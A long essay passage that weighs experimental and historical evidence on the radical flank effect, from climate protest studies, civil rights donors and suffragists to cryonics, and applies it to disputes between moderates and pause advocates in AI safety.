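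As people became more aware of Just Stop Oil, they identified more with Friends of the Earth and supported it more. This happened within two weeks, while drivers were stuck in traffic and newspapers were attacking the protesters. It suggests that contrast occurs with real groups as well as with the imaginary ones in questionnaires.

The study provides weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would, because the researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the blockade. The United Nations also held its annual climate summit that month. The summit might have made some people more interested in climate change, so that they both noticed Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without comparing the two groups.

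### An experiment that varied distancing

Simpson and colleagues expected moderates to gain more support if they explicitly separated themselves from the radicals, but didn't test this. An Austrian team tested it in *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 adults. They adapted the climate experiment and again described a first group as either peaceful or radical. This time the second, moderate group publicly endorsed what the first had done or distanced itself from it. The table gives average support for the moderate group.

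| Moderate group's position | First group peaceful | First group radical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the first group | 3.84 | 3.96 | +0.12 |
| Distances itself | 3.72 | 4.60 | +0.88 |

The radicals did not reliably increase support for moderates who endorsed them. When the moderates distanced themselves instead, their support rose by about half a standard deviation, and participants' willingness to act for them rose almost as much. Participants saw the moderates who kept their distance as less radical and identified with them more.

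This is the best experimental evidence that distancing helps the people who do it. But the moderates in the experiment could only endorse the radicals or distance themselves from them, while most real organisations can also say nothing. The moderates in Simpson and colleagues' study said nothing and gained about 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for endorsement and 0.48 for distancing in Austria. The comparison is rough because the countries and questions differ, but it suggests that moderates who say nothing miss much of the possible gain without being harmed.

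When the first group was peaceful, moderates who distanced themselves from it got about the same support as those who endorsed it, but participants rated them slightly less warm (4.05 versus 4.43). Distancing may just seem unfriendly if the audience can't see a reason for it, such as shocking behaviour by the ally.

### Why the results disagree

Radicals can lose support for themselves and raise it for moderates because people who dislike a tactic such as stone-throwing can support a group that doesn't use it. In Simpson and colleagues' animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24. A movement might still accept this trade if the moderates are the ones who negotiate with the government, but it might not if the radicals need volunteers.

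Dasch and colleagues found that the contrast can also reduce support for the radicals. They gave participants invented newspaper articles about protest movements with two groups, and varied which groups were violent. In a British experiment with 485 people, about a university cutting its sustainable catering, the peaceful group gained support when it appeared beside a violent one. In an American experiment with 455 people, about fracking, the moderates showed no clear gain, but the violent group had less support beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one. People who sympathised with the anti-fracking cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. Moderates who sharpen a contrast may therefore reduce support for the radicals as well as gain support themselves.

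The studies in which moderates gained are harder to reconcile with those in which they didn't. The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no gain for a more moderate climate group. A representative sample of 8,001 French people read about one of four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about the extreme protests were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger for more extreme protests.

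*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) found that radical protest neither helped nor hurt moderates in Germany. The researchers gave 1,698 people one of three news reports about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. Approval of the protesters' actions averaged 8.0 on an 11-point scale when they demonstrated in a park and 5.9 when they blocked the street. Support for their demands and feelings towards Fridays for Future stayed the same. Most participants were men and the sample leaned left, but the pattern was similar in other groups.

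One possible explanation is that a contrast effect requires a moderate group to compare with the radicals. Joly and colleagues' participants read about a single protest and had to rely on their own impressions of Fridays for Future, whereas Simpson and colleagues presented a moderate group to people who had just read about the radicals. The German participants also started with strong impressions, after months of news about Last Generation. Among those who read about the peaceful demonstration in the park, 23% apparently misremembered it and later said that the activists had blocked a street.

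Violence may matter too. According to the University of Hamburg article, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen of research on the radical flank effect found that radicals usually either help or hurt moderates, and that harm seemed more likely if the radicals used violence. Hendrik Meyer, a Hamburg researcher, suggested that blocking cars may seem as serious a transgression in Germany as violence does elsewhere. His suggestion fits the poor results for road blockades. But violence can't be the whole explanation, because moderates in Simpson and colleagues' study gained support when radicals threw stones and bottles.

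Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues argue in *When Are Social Protests Effective?* that researchers disagree partly because they study different audiences and outcomes. They reviewed earlier work and found that peaceful protest was best at getting sympathetic people to join, while disruptive protest did more to win support for policy changes among people who resisted the cause. In the French results, disruption reduced average support for climate policies. That doesn't fit the review's findings neatly, but an average can hide opposite reactions in different parts of an audience.

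Concern about a problem can rise even when support for the protesters falls. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments that Jarren Nylund and colleagues at the University of Queensland ran with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Participants thought activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building were more immoral than those who held a rally, and supported them less. But in the British experiment, the extreme protest left people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it. The French sample was 16 times as large and the researchers asked about policies with real costs, so it is better evidence of political support. Nylund's result is more relevant to someone trying to spread concern about a danger.

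James Ozden, who has studied the effects of protest, raises a different objection to experiments of this kind in *Feinberg et al., 2020*. Researchers make sure everyone reads about a protest, while in real life far more people hear about a blockade than a march. An extreme protest could therefore persuade a smaller share of the people who hear about it and still win more support in total. This argument works only if hearing about the protest increases support on average. The French comparison with a control group suggests that it reduces support, in which case a bigger audience would add to the loss.

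### When the net effect changes sign

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how the same protest can help moderates in one country and hurt them in another. Suppose radicals block a motorway and everybody hears about it. Among people who can tell the radicals from a moderate group, contrast raises support for the moderates by 6 percentage points. Among people who lump the two together, contamination lowers it by 4 points. If *s* is the share of the audience who can tell them apart, the average change is

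6*s* − 4(1 − *s*) = 10*s* − 4.

The moderates neither gain nor lose support if 40% of people can tell the groups apart. They lose 1 point if only 30% can, and gain 2 points if 60% can. The effect can therefore switch between negative and positive even if neither group changes.

Now suppose the moderates condemn the blockade, and this raises the share from 30% to 55%. The average change goes from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 1.5, an improvement of 2.5 points. But the public quarrel may also put people off. If it lowers the moderates' support by 2 points across the whole audience, they end up half a point below where they were before the blockade, which is still half a point better than if they had kept quiet. If the condemnation raised the share only to 45%, the improvement would be 1.5 points, and the same 2-point loss would leave them half a point worse off than if they had kept quiet.

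In an audience where 90% of people already know the difference between the groups, condemning the blockade could add at most 1 point. Distancing therefore helps most with people who confuse the groups but will listen to an explanation. It does little with experts who can already tell the groups apart, or with viewers who see the blockade but never hear the moderates' reply.

The example covers only the moderates' popularity. Condemning the radicals could make the moderates more popular and still leave the audience less worried about the danger both groups are trying to prevent, so the choice that most helps an organisation can differ from the one that most helps its cause.

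### How far the experiments apply to AI

None of these experiments were about AI. Most people in Europe and the United States have heard about climate change for decades and formed a view of it. Nylund suggested that this familiarity may be why dislike of activists didn't reduce support for climate action. Someone who first hears about AI extinction risk at a protest outside an AI company has little else to judge the warning by, and may find it harder to reject the protesters without also rejecting the warning.

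The experiments also measured reactions to one or two short texts, mostly by asking people what they thought or intended to do. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, instead had participants work on a task and then decide whether to give real money to a climate-related cause. Simpson, Dasch and their colleagues relied on stated intentions, so the small gains they found might not turn into signatures or donations. People who follow AI policy have also seen the same moderates repeat the same disclaimer for three years, which none of these experiments reproduced.

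The most important difference is what the moderates reject. In the Austrian experiment, they distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. An environmentalist can condemn stone-throwing without disputing how fast the planet is warming, so listeners have no reason to become less worried about it. People in AI safety who distance themselves from one another often reject an estimate of the danger itself, as Nanda did when he objected to a risk above 98%. The Austrian result can't show how a newcomer would react to that kind of distancing. To find out, researchers would need to have one speaker reject an ally's tactics and another reject the ally's estimate, then ask listeners how dangerous they think AI is and whom they trust.

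## What past movements show

Real movements last for decades, which gives moderates time to condemn their radical allies, work with them or change their minds about them, while participants in an experiment read about both groups for only a few minutes. But historical cases provide weaker evidence about cause and effect than experiments do, because we can't observe how a movement would have gone without its radicals.

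### Money, laws and votes in the American civil rights movement

In the early 1960s, several organisations used different methods to fight racial segregation in the United States. The oldest, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), relied mainly on lawsuits and lobbying. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), a report on the movement's donors, describes how the others divided the work. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), mostly Black southern students, led sit-ins and voter registration drives. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) pioneered the Freedom Rides, in which Black and white passengers defied segregation on southern buses. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) supported Martin Luther King's work as the movement's public leader.

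King openly used the existence of angrier people as an argument. In April 1963, he wrote "Letter from Birmingham Jail" in reply to eight white clergymen who had called the protests in Birmingham, Alabama, unwise and untimely. He placed himself between Black people who had grown used to segregation and Black nationalists, whose bitterness he thought came dangerously close to advocating violence. He warned that millions of Black Americans would turn to the nationalists if white people refused to support nonviolent protest. King rejected the nationalists' hatred but said that real injustice had caused it. A reader who accepted this kind of distancing would have become more worried about segregation.

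Nobody can isolate the letter's effect, because newspapers and television also showed police turning dogs and fire hoses on young marchers that spring. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) cites polls in which the share of Americans naming civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963.

Haines's evidence that militants helped moderates mostly concerns money. He collected figures on the outside income of seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, and counted a rise in a moderate group's income as a sign that radicals had helped it. In a review of his book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan (1990) wrote that the moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957, while SNCC's and CORE's generally fell after 1965. Morgan objected that 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing. SCLC and CORE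 had refused to release their complete accounts. This may matter less than it seems, because Haines had thorough records for the moderate groups, whose income he was trying to explain.

Donors' explanations from the time suggest that some cared whether groups distanced themselves from extreme statements. JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support, Charged with Anti-Semitism*, a 1966 news report, relayed a New York Times survey of northern liberals. That February, an official of a local CORE chapter had said during a school dispute that Hitler hadn't killed enough Jews. CORE eventually expelled him and suspended the chapter, but several major Jewish contributors had already left its advisory board, and many Jews thought the national office had reacted too slowly. CORE said its contributions dropped "significantly". One Jewish charity executive moved his support to the moderate National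 Urban League and another fund, and the NAACP reported "a new peak" in contributions.

Contributions to King's organisation, SCLC, also fell, from $1.5 million in 1965 to under $1 million in 1966, although it had remained nonviolent. The Times grouped it with the militants. SCLC was more moderate than the Black nationalists, but it could evidently still look militant compared with the NAACP. A former CORE official said instead that white northerners had given generously while the problem was in the South, but gave less when activists turned to northern cities. If he was right, some donors were avoiding demands that affected them, and no disavowal would have kept their money.

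ProQuest's guide to the NAACP's papers lists a letter in which the organisation's director, Roy Wilkins, explained why it would not take part in a conference on Black Power in September 1966. Wilkins told Reader's Digest that the term "black power" "means anti-white power", according to the encyclopedia entry *Roy Wilkins*. In 1968 he announced a plan to use young activists' energy. By 1969, some Black Americans were calling him an "Uncle Tom", and one revolutionary group had put him on an assassination list.

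The NAACP's income rose while it was distancing itself, but donors had other reasons to give. The Ford Foundation raised its grants relating to African Americans from 2.5% of its domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970. The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that this coincided with new leadership and with pressure from the foundation's staff. Riots may have influenced both, but we can't tell from the income figures. More money doesn't necessarily mean more progress, either. *The Price of Civil Rights* traces a major change in the NAACP's agenda earlier in the century to its biggest funder at the time, the Garland Fund.

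According to Morgan, Haines also credited militants with helping to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. He argued that Congress passed both during a crisis in which many Black people seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods, and that lawmakers could then meet the NAACP's old demands as the milder option. The argument doesn't fit every group he cited. The Black Panther Party formed in October 1966, so it can't have helped pass either law.

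Wasow compared presidential votes from 1964 to 1972 in American counties with and without a Black-led protest within 100 miles in the two years before each election. Democrats were by then the party more closely associated with civil rights. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, while protests in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

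This comparison could mislead if violence tended to break out where voters were already turning against the Democrats. Researchers can't assign protests to counties at random, as Wasow noted in Science News' *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*, so he used rainfall instead. Violent protests followed King's assassination on 4 April 1968, but fewer people protest when it rains. Wasow used rainfall in the following week to predict where violence would occur, and estimated that the violence lowered the Democrats' vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in counties at least 90% white. Rain earlier or later that month, when there were few protests, had no clear connection with the vote, which makes it less likely that rainy counties simply voted differently for other reasons.

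To see whether the violence decided the election, Wasow simulated it 10,000 times without the 137 violent protests of that April. He assumed that each protest had lowered the Democratic vote share in nearby areas by about 2 percentage points, much less than the rainfall estimate. Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic candidate, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

Haines and Wasow can both be right. Militancy may have brought moderate organisations more money while helping to elect a president who campaigned on law and order. The New York Times ran more and longer articles about violent protests and placed them closer to the front page, but newspaper articles about these protests were more likely to use words such as "police" and "shot", and less likely to mention civil rights. Politicians responded with both concessions and punishments. The Civil Rights Act of 1968 banned discrimination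 in housing and included an anti-riot measure that conservatives wanted.

Wasow's results provide little evidence about the effect of distancing, because he didn't record which voters had heard moderates condemn the violence. Wilkins had been publicly rejecting militancy for years by 1968, and white voters near the riots still moved towards Nixon, though they might have moved further if he had kept quiet.

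### British suffragists and suffragettes

Moderate campaigners for women's votes in Britain at first defended the militants but later condemned them. The National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, led by Millicent Fawcett, lobbied politicians and held meetings. The Women's Social and Political Union, which Emmeline Pankhurst founded in 1903, interrupted ministers' speeches and sought arrest. Its members later smashed windows and set fire to buildings. Both organisations wanted women to have the vote on the same terms as men, and disagreed mainly about tactics.

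In 1906, Fawcett gave a banquet for militants who had just left prison. She said they had done more in twelve months to make women's suffrage a matter of practical politics than her own supporters had in twelve years. Her attitude changed as the militants began throwing stones, and by 1909 the National Union had formally condemned violence. The union kept growing and had more than 50,000 members by 1914. This fits the idea that militants attract attention and moderates who keep their distance gain recruits. Women may also have joined simply because the cause was becoming more popular.

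Events in Parliament are just as hard to interpret. In 1911 a women's suffrage bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons by 167 votes. In March 1912, weeks after militants smashed windows across London's West End, a similar bill lost by 14. Many suffragists blamed the militants. But Irish Nationalist MPs also turned against the bill, fearing it would endanger the government and its plan for Irish home rule, and a coal strike kept some Labour MPs away. With such a small margin, any of these factors could have decided the vote.

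The National Union's condemnations didn't reach everyone. In the summer of 1913 its members marched to London from all over England and Wales to show how many law-abiding women wanted the vote. Crowds along some routes mistook them for militants and attacked them. Afterwards the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, who had long opposed women's suffrage, agreed to meet a deputation from the National Union. Distancing seems to have worked better on a politician who dealt with both groups than on bystanders who saw women marching with banners.

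The militants suspended their campaign when war broke out in 1914, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification. Historians have credited women's war work, decades of lobbying, the need to rewrite the voting rules for returning soldiers, and politicians' fear that militancy would resume. Fawcett's break with the militants may have made it easier for Parliament to concede without seeming to reward arson. But the break had happened nine years earlier, so it can't explain the timing by itself.

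### McKibben's divestment campaign

Bill McKibben resembles the people called radical in AI safety more closely than the suffragettes do, because his demand was drastic but his methods were mostly lawful. McKibben, a writer who co-founded the climate group 350.org, began a campaign in 2012 for universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. He argued that the industry's reserves contained about five times as much carbon as the world could burn while keeping warming below 2°C. He concluded that the companies' business plans were incompatible with a safe climate and that activists should treat the companies as enemies.

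Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who study organisations, used software to map which people and ideas appeared together in about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. They tracked how the map changed as McKibben's divestment campaign entered the debate. Divestment itself gained limited support, but a carbon tax and other liberal policies that had been marginal in the American debate received more attention and were treated more seriously. This looks like a shift in the Overton window.

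Many institutions rejected McKibben's demand to divest from fossil fuels without disputing the danger of climate change. When Harvard's president, Drew Faust, refused to divest in 2013, she called climate change one of the world's most consequential challenges. Readers of her statement would have learned that Harvard disliked divestment but took climate change seriously. Faust was a target of the campaign and not an ally, but moderates can also refuse a demand while affirming the danger.

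The evidence that McKibben caused the shift is suggestive at best. The United Nations' climate panel published a major report in 2013 and 2014, and governments were preparing for the 2015 Paris climate summit, so journalists had other reasons to write about carbon taxes. Congress also didn't pass a carbon tax, despite the shift in news coverage. Still, Schifeling and Hoffman followed the debate for years, which may be why they found that a radical demand had an effect, while Simpson and colleagues' short experiments found no clear effect.

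### Scientists who shunned the visionaries

Wilkins and Fawcett condemned tactics, and Faust refused a demand, but in cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, established scientists rejected the advocates' factual claims. Many people in AI safety do the same when they distance themselves from Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger. Luke Muehlhauser examined both fields in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He chose his cases partly because they seemed to resemble AI risk research as it stood in 2016.

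Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer sustain them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Companies preserved only about 250 people between the 1960s and 2017. The established scientists whose work was closest to cryonics were cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living things. According to a history by a cryonicist, who Muehlhauser warned may be biased, cryobiologists tried to keep cryonics out of their field. They called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. In their professional societies, they passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and they changed the bylaws to keep out new members with such links. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. They also urged California's funeral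 regulator to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology, described in a popular 1986 book how tiny machines could build objects by bonding atoms one at a time. Like Yudkowsky, he also warned of a possible catastrophe, in which the machines might copy themselves out of control. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that the machines were impossible, and in 2003 accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". Drexler had little part in the US government's nanotechnology programme, which favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is that work. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics paid little explicit attention to Drexler's idea, although they were working on techniques that might one day make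 it possible, such as building structures out of DNA.

In both cases the scientists who distanced themselves did well. Cryobiologists kept their field's reputation, and chemists got the public money and the use of the word "nanotechnology" for their own work. The advocates got no talent or funding from the scientists best placed to provide them.

Muehlhauser thought the advocates might have been partly responsible for this. They sought publicity before doing much technical work, which annoyed scientists who thought their own research deserved the attention. Some scientists wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates also wrote dismissively about the people they needed to recruit. Muehlhauser stressed that he was very uncertain about this, since the two fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

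That uncertainty limits what anyone can learn about distancing from these cases, because the cryobiologists' rejection would have looked the same to an outsider whether or not revival is possible. If it is impossible, they saved the public from false hope and did little harm, but if it is possible, they delayed something valuable and made their mistake harder to discover, because young scientists would have risked their careers by testing the idea.

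AI safety once faced similar treatment from academics but overcame it. Researchers did technical work that their colleagues could judge, and prominent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. AI systems also improved until human-level AI no longer seemed absurd, whereas nobody has revived a preserved person. A claim can probably survive a lot of distancing if events keep supporting it. But advocates of a true claim about the distant future may have to wait decades for that support, and people worried about extinction need to act before there is proof.

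### Counting campaigns

Individual cases can be disputed, so political scientists have also compared large numbers of campaigns. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%. Their study compares nonviolent campaigns with violent ones, so it doesn't show how an armed fringe affects a peaceful majority within the same movement.

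Chenoweth and Kurt Schock addressed that in 2015 with data on 106 mainly nonviolent mass campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all with very large aims such as removing a government or ending foreign rule. They compared campaigns that took place alongside an armed struggle with those that didn't, and found no general effect of armed struggle on the chance of success. They did find signs of indirect harm, since campaigns alongside an armed struggle attracted fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants were less likely to succeed. Their case studies had mixed results. In South Africa between 1983 and 1994, for example, armed resistance seems to have both helped and hurt the peaceful campaign against apartheid.

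Elizabeth Tompkins, who followed nonviolent campaigns year by year, found that governments were more likely to use repression, and used it more severely, when a campaign had a radical flank. This could explain why fewer people took part in such campaigns, since ordinary supporters may stay at home if they expect soldiers to shoot. But the government's brutality could also have come first, leading some people to take up arms and keeping peaceful protesters at home.

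In an older study of 53 American protest groups, however, the sociologist William Gamson found that those willing to use force tended to do better than those that weren't. Wasow notes that Gamson's cases end in 1945, before television could show violence to a national audience. Gamson suggested that force might work only when the public was already inclined to excuse it.

None of these studies measured whether moderates disavowed the people who used force. The results give campaigners good reason to avoid violence, and some reason to hope that others avoid it too. They offer almost no guidance on whether campaigners should distance themselves from an author who thinks extinction is nearly certain, because writing an alarming book has very little in common with armed struggle.

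### How well the analogies fit AI

People who draw lessons from history usually study movements that won, and this can make radicals look more useful than they were. Suppose that 80 of 100 movements have a radical flank, and that a quarter of movements succeed with or without one. Of the 25 that succeed, 20 will have had radicals. A historian who studied only the successes might conclude that radicals are nearly essential, although in this example they make no difference. Studying the failures as well would expose the error, because 60 of those 75 movements also had radicals.

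Scholars have criticized research on the radical flank effect for choosing cases by their outcome. Rooney's bachelor's thesis, *Harmony in Discord* (2024), sets out to test when radicals help moderates, but Rooney chose the civil rights movement because earlier scholars had found that radicals helped there. A study of one such case can suggest how radicals help, but it can't show how often they do. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology are useful partly because they grew slowly or failed, though Muehlhauser chose them for their resemblance to AI risk rather than at random.

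The famous movements also acted for people who were already suffering. A white viewer who distrusted every civil rights leader could still see a policeman's dog attack a teenager. Wasow found that when police attacked peaceful marchers, newspapers still tended to describe the protest as a struggle for rights. People worried about AI are mostly forecasting a harm that the public can't yet see. This makes association with people who damage the forecasters' credibility more dangerous in AI safety than it was for the NAACP, and so strengthens the case for distancing.

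For the same reason, distancing can do more damage when it concerns the forecast itself. When Wilkins rejected Black Power, people could still see that segregation had not ended, and when Fawcett condemned arson, they still knew that women could not vote. When an AI researcher rejects a colleague's estimate, listeners can't see a similar wrong that would keep them worried.

Ryan Enos, a political scientist who has studied the effects of riots, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that people should be cautious about drawing lessons from the 1960s, because racial politics has changed and the destruction then was far greater than in recent unrest. A protest outside an AI company resembles the 1960s riots even less. Wasow added that a small amount of violence might have different effects from the more than 750 violent protests in his data.

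Expert opinion also matters more in AI safety than it did in the struggle for civil rights. Muehlhauser describes one movement, now known as neoliberalism, that succeeded largely by persuading intellectuals. In the 1930s and 1940s, a small group of economists and other scholars set out to revive unfashionable free-market ideas. Friedrich Hayek urged them to cultivate academics and journalists over decades instead of seeking quick political victories, and he encouraged utopian thinking about what their ideas could achieve. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, the group had a developed alternative ready for politicians to use.

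Hayek's example suggests that a movement of experts can become respectable without giving up its ambitious ideas. But Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason the movement succeeded may have been that its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who paid to spread them. A halt to frontier AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal, so its supporters can't expect similar help. They depend more on the public believing them, and the public will look to other AI researchers when deciding whether to do so. Cryonics shows how little advocates can do once experts in the closest field have rejected their idea. An AI researcher who publicly rejects a warning therefore probably has more influence over what the public believes than Fawcett or Wilkins had when they condemned the militants in their movements.

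## Whether moderates and radicals in AI safety weaken each other

Some people in AI safety who want to halt AI development accuse moderates of weakening the cause by making a halt look unnecessary. Some moderates think radicals weaken it by driving away the officials and company staff who could reduce the danger now.

### How a middle position could make a halt look needless

Scholars usually ask how radicals make moderates look reasonable. In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Simon Lermen argues that moderates can also make other people look radical. If a debate has only two positions, such as going ahead and stopping, neither is an obvious extreme. If someone then proposes a compromise, stopping becomes one end of a range. Lermen calls this the reasonable moderate effect and describes it as a strategy for pushing a sensible position out of the Overton window.

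He illustrates it with three explorers looking for treasure in a cave. Stones start to fall, partly because some of them have been chipping at the walls. One explorer wants to go deeper and says people have always predicted collapses that never come. Another wants to leave at once because they lack the equipment and expertise to stay safely. The third, a moderate, suggests helmets and a slower descent, tells the others not to let "cave doomers" distract them, and says coordination is impossible anyway. Then a big rock falls. It might have been a good moment to turn back, but the moderate uses it to persuade the reckless explorer to wear a helmet.

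The moral depends on what the reckless explorer would have done without the moderate. Someone who thinks caves never collapse might have ignored the rock and carried on bareheaded. It also depends on how well helmets work. Suppose the explorers have a 30% chance of dying if they go on unprotected and a 2% chance if they turn back. After the rock falls, they have a 20% chance of turning back if nobody suggests helmets, and 12% if somebody does. Without the suggestion, their overall risk is

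0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%.

If the danger of going on with helmets is 24%, suggesting them lowers the overall risk to about 21.4%, even though it makes turning back less likely. If helmets only reduce that danger to 29%, the overall risk rises to about 25.8%. On these numbers, the moderate helps if helmets reduce the danger to below about 27.5%. So people have reason to see moderates as harmful if they think the companies' safety measures are nearly useless, but not if they think the measures work well.

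Lermen's moderate hands out helmets but also attacks the idea of leaving, by mocking "cave doomers" and declaring coordination impossible. An explorer could instead hand out helmets and say, "I think we should leave, but wear this until we do." Much of the harm in the story may therefore come from distancing, which moderates could stop while continuing their work.

One member of the community similarly argues that solving the most visible safety problems can make matters worse, because a company that would have held back an obviously dangerous product may then release one with dangers that are harder to see. Another replied that this overestimates how willing companies are to wait, since they release models that people can still trick into offering help with terrorism, although the models aren't yet capable enough to help much.

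The closest real case to Lermen's story may be Amodei's January essay, which sets out two opposite views of whether AI could turn on people and then offers a "more moderate" one. He recommends limited rules until there is evidence to support stronger ones. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* describes his position as a middle path between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed to a Twitter summary with 3 million views that mainly presented Amodei as the reasonable one between two extremes.

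Neither example shows that readers became less willing to support a halt. Amodei also wrote that there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, and supporters of a halt could quote him on that. The experiments on radical flanks are only suggestive here. Dasch and colleagues found evidence that moderates can reduce support for radicals, but that evidence is about violent tactics rather than demands.

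The activist Mikhail Samin makes the more serious accusation that Anthropic lobbied against regulation and mostly didn't support SB 1047, the California safety bill. He also says that its co-founder Jack Clark talks about alignment in public but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists in private meetings with officials. If he is right, Anthropic not only made a halt look extreme by comparison but also argued against much weaker rules. But Samin is a committed critic, and officials who attended the meetings would be better witnesses.

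### Shlegeris's defence of moderate work

Shlegeris thinks moderate work helps people keep their beliefs accurate. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he describes looking for changes that AI companies could make on a small safety budget, and trying to get that budget raised a little. The company staff he talks to know the technology well, so they notice if he bluffs, and if they find a hole in his argument, he has to fix it or change his mind. He can also make a specific request and see whether anyone acts on it.

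Campaigners for a halt mostly address politicians and the public, who know much less about AI and have little time to spend on it. Shlegeris thinks addressing these audiences rewards confidence and slogans, and that people who work on radical policy often seem sloppy and out of touch with reality.

He agreed that moderates can become too friendly with the companies, and said the advantage he described was not a strong reason to think moderates had the right strategy. He is excited about many radical projects and could imagine working on them. He works outside the companies and believes people inside them face substantial risks to their judgment. He wrote the essay in about 20 minutes and later thought he should have spent longer.

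Yudkowsky replied that people who want to seem moderate end up believing whatever sounds moderate. His examples were two analyses by people at Open Philanthropy, one that put the median date for human-level AI at about 2050 and another that put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. He accepted corrections to a date and another detail. Shlegeris was mostly defending moderate methods, and a reader pointed out that someone can use these while holding extreme beliefs, as a voter with unusual politics may choose whichever ordinary party seems less bad.

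Another reader observed that nearly all the advantages Shlegeris listed would apply even more to a physicist. This reader compared the essay to telling someone to look for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Working out how to improve safety on a small budget is much easier than working out how to stop a worldwide race, so moderates may be right more often because their questions are easier. A defender of the essay had said that moderates and radicals were working on much the same questions, but later decided that this was about half wrong.

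The feedback Shlegeris values also comes from people with their own blind spots. Someone who has to persuade company staff tends to adopt the staff's assumptions about what is possible, and finds it harder to think badly of them after years of friendly conversation. One reader replied that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who generally aren't doing anything bad.

Some activists didn't recognise themselves in Shlegeris's description. A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning described a campaign about Google DeepMind breaking its testing commitments, in which the organisers considered how the company's staff would feel. The volunteer wanted real conversations with people at the leading companies but struggled to get them. Some of the difference Shlegeris noticed may therefore come from access to staff, which the companies control. The volunteer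 also thought that radicals prepare an audience for moderates, so that the two work like a pincer.

The moderates' effect on public concern depends mostly on who hears their criticism. A reader noted that moderates have relationships with AI companies to protect, whereas radicals can speak freely. Shlegeris agreed that this constraint was real, but thought it harmed the group's understanding more than any individual's. He said he makes his harsher remarks privately, sometimes to large groups. If other moderates do the same, newcomers will hear less alarm from them than company staff do. Moderates can still criticize AI companies publicly, as Shlegeris did when he wrote in the same essay that they were "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

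### Whether criticism is sabotage

In 2026 several of these people argued about whether radicals were sabotaging moderate work. Someone had asked what effective altruists had done badly about AI risk, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered on Twitter that they had supplied early money and talent to two leading AI companies and had introduced a habit of managing impressions instead of saying what they thought.

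He said that Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" refused to speculate about dangers that nobody could yet observe. In his view, they assumed until proven wrong that alignment was under control and that governments couldn't cooperate. He also said they played down their concerns to gain allies and influence.

Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had publicly put the chance of doom at 50% and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development. Alexander said that such people don't call every plan except a pause hopeless, since they don't believe that it is.

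Alexander then accused MIRI of doing the real damage by introducing DeepMind to its funders and getting Altman and Musk interested in AI. In a desperate situation, he wanted different people to try different plans in the hope that one would work. He thought most of the field was doing this, while MIRI and a few pause advocates tried to sabotage every plan except their own. He argued that if they had got their way, Anthropic wouldn't exist, and less careful companies would be running the same race a couple of years later. He supported the campaign for a pause in theory, but feared that its supporters would use any help to attack other safety advocates. He has also said he is undecided about whether working within the system is better than activism, so his complaint was largely about how activists treat those who choose differently.

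Bensinger asked how his criticism would hurt anyone's plan. He doubted that a researcher at Anthropic would get depressed and give up because someone at MIRI had criticised the company. If his claims were false, he said, Alexander could point that out, but they would be no more of a betrayal than false praise. He also asked why Amodei's criticism of MIRI counted as cooperation if MIRI staff's criticism of Amodei counted as betraying the cause.

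Bensinger also did not accept that a few frank quotations proved Anthropic candid. Amodei had given his 25% estimate only because an interviewer asked him for a number, and few outsiders would know what "really, really badly" meant. Bensinger thought the fair test was whether the company's average statement, weighted by how prominently it was published, made clear to uninformed people how dangerous the situation was.

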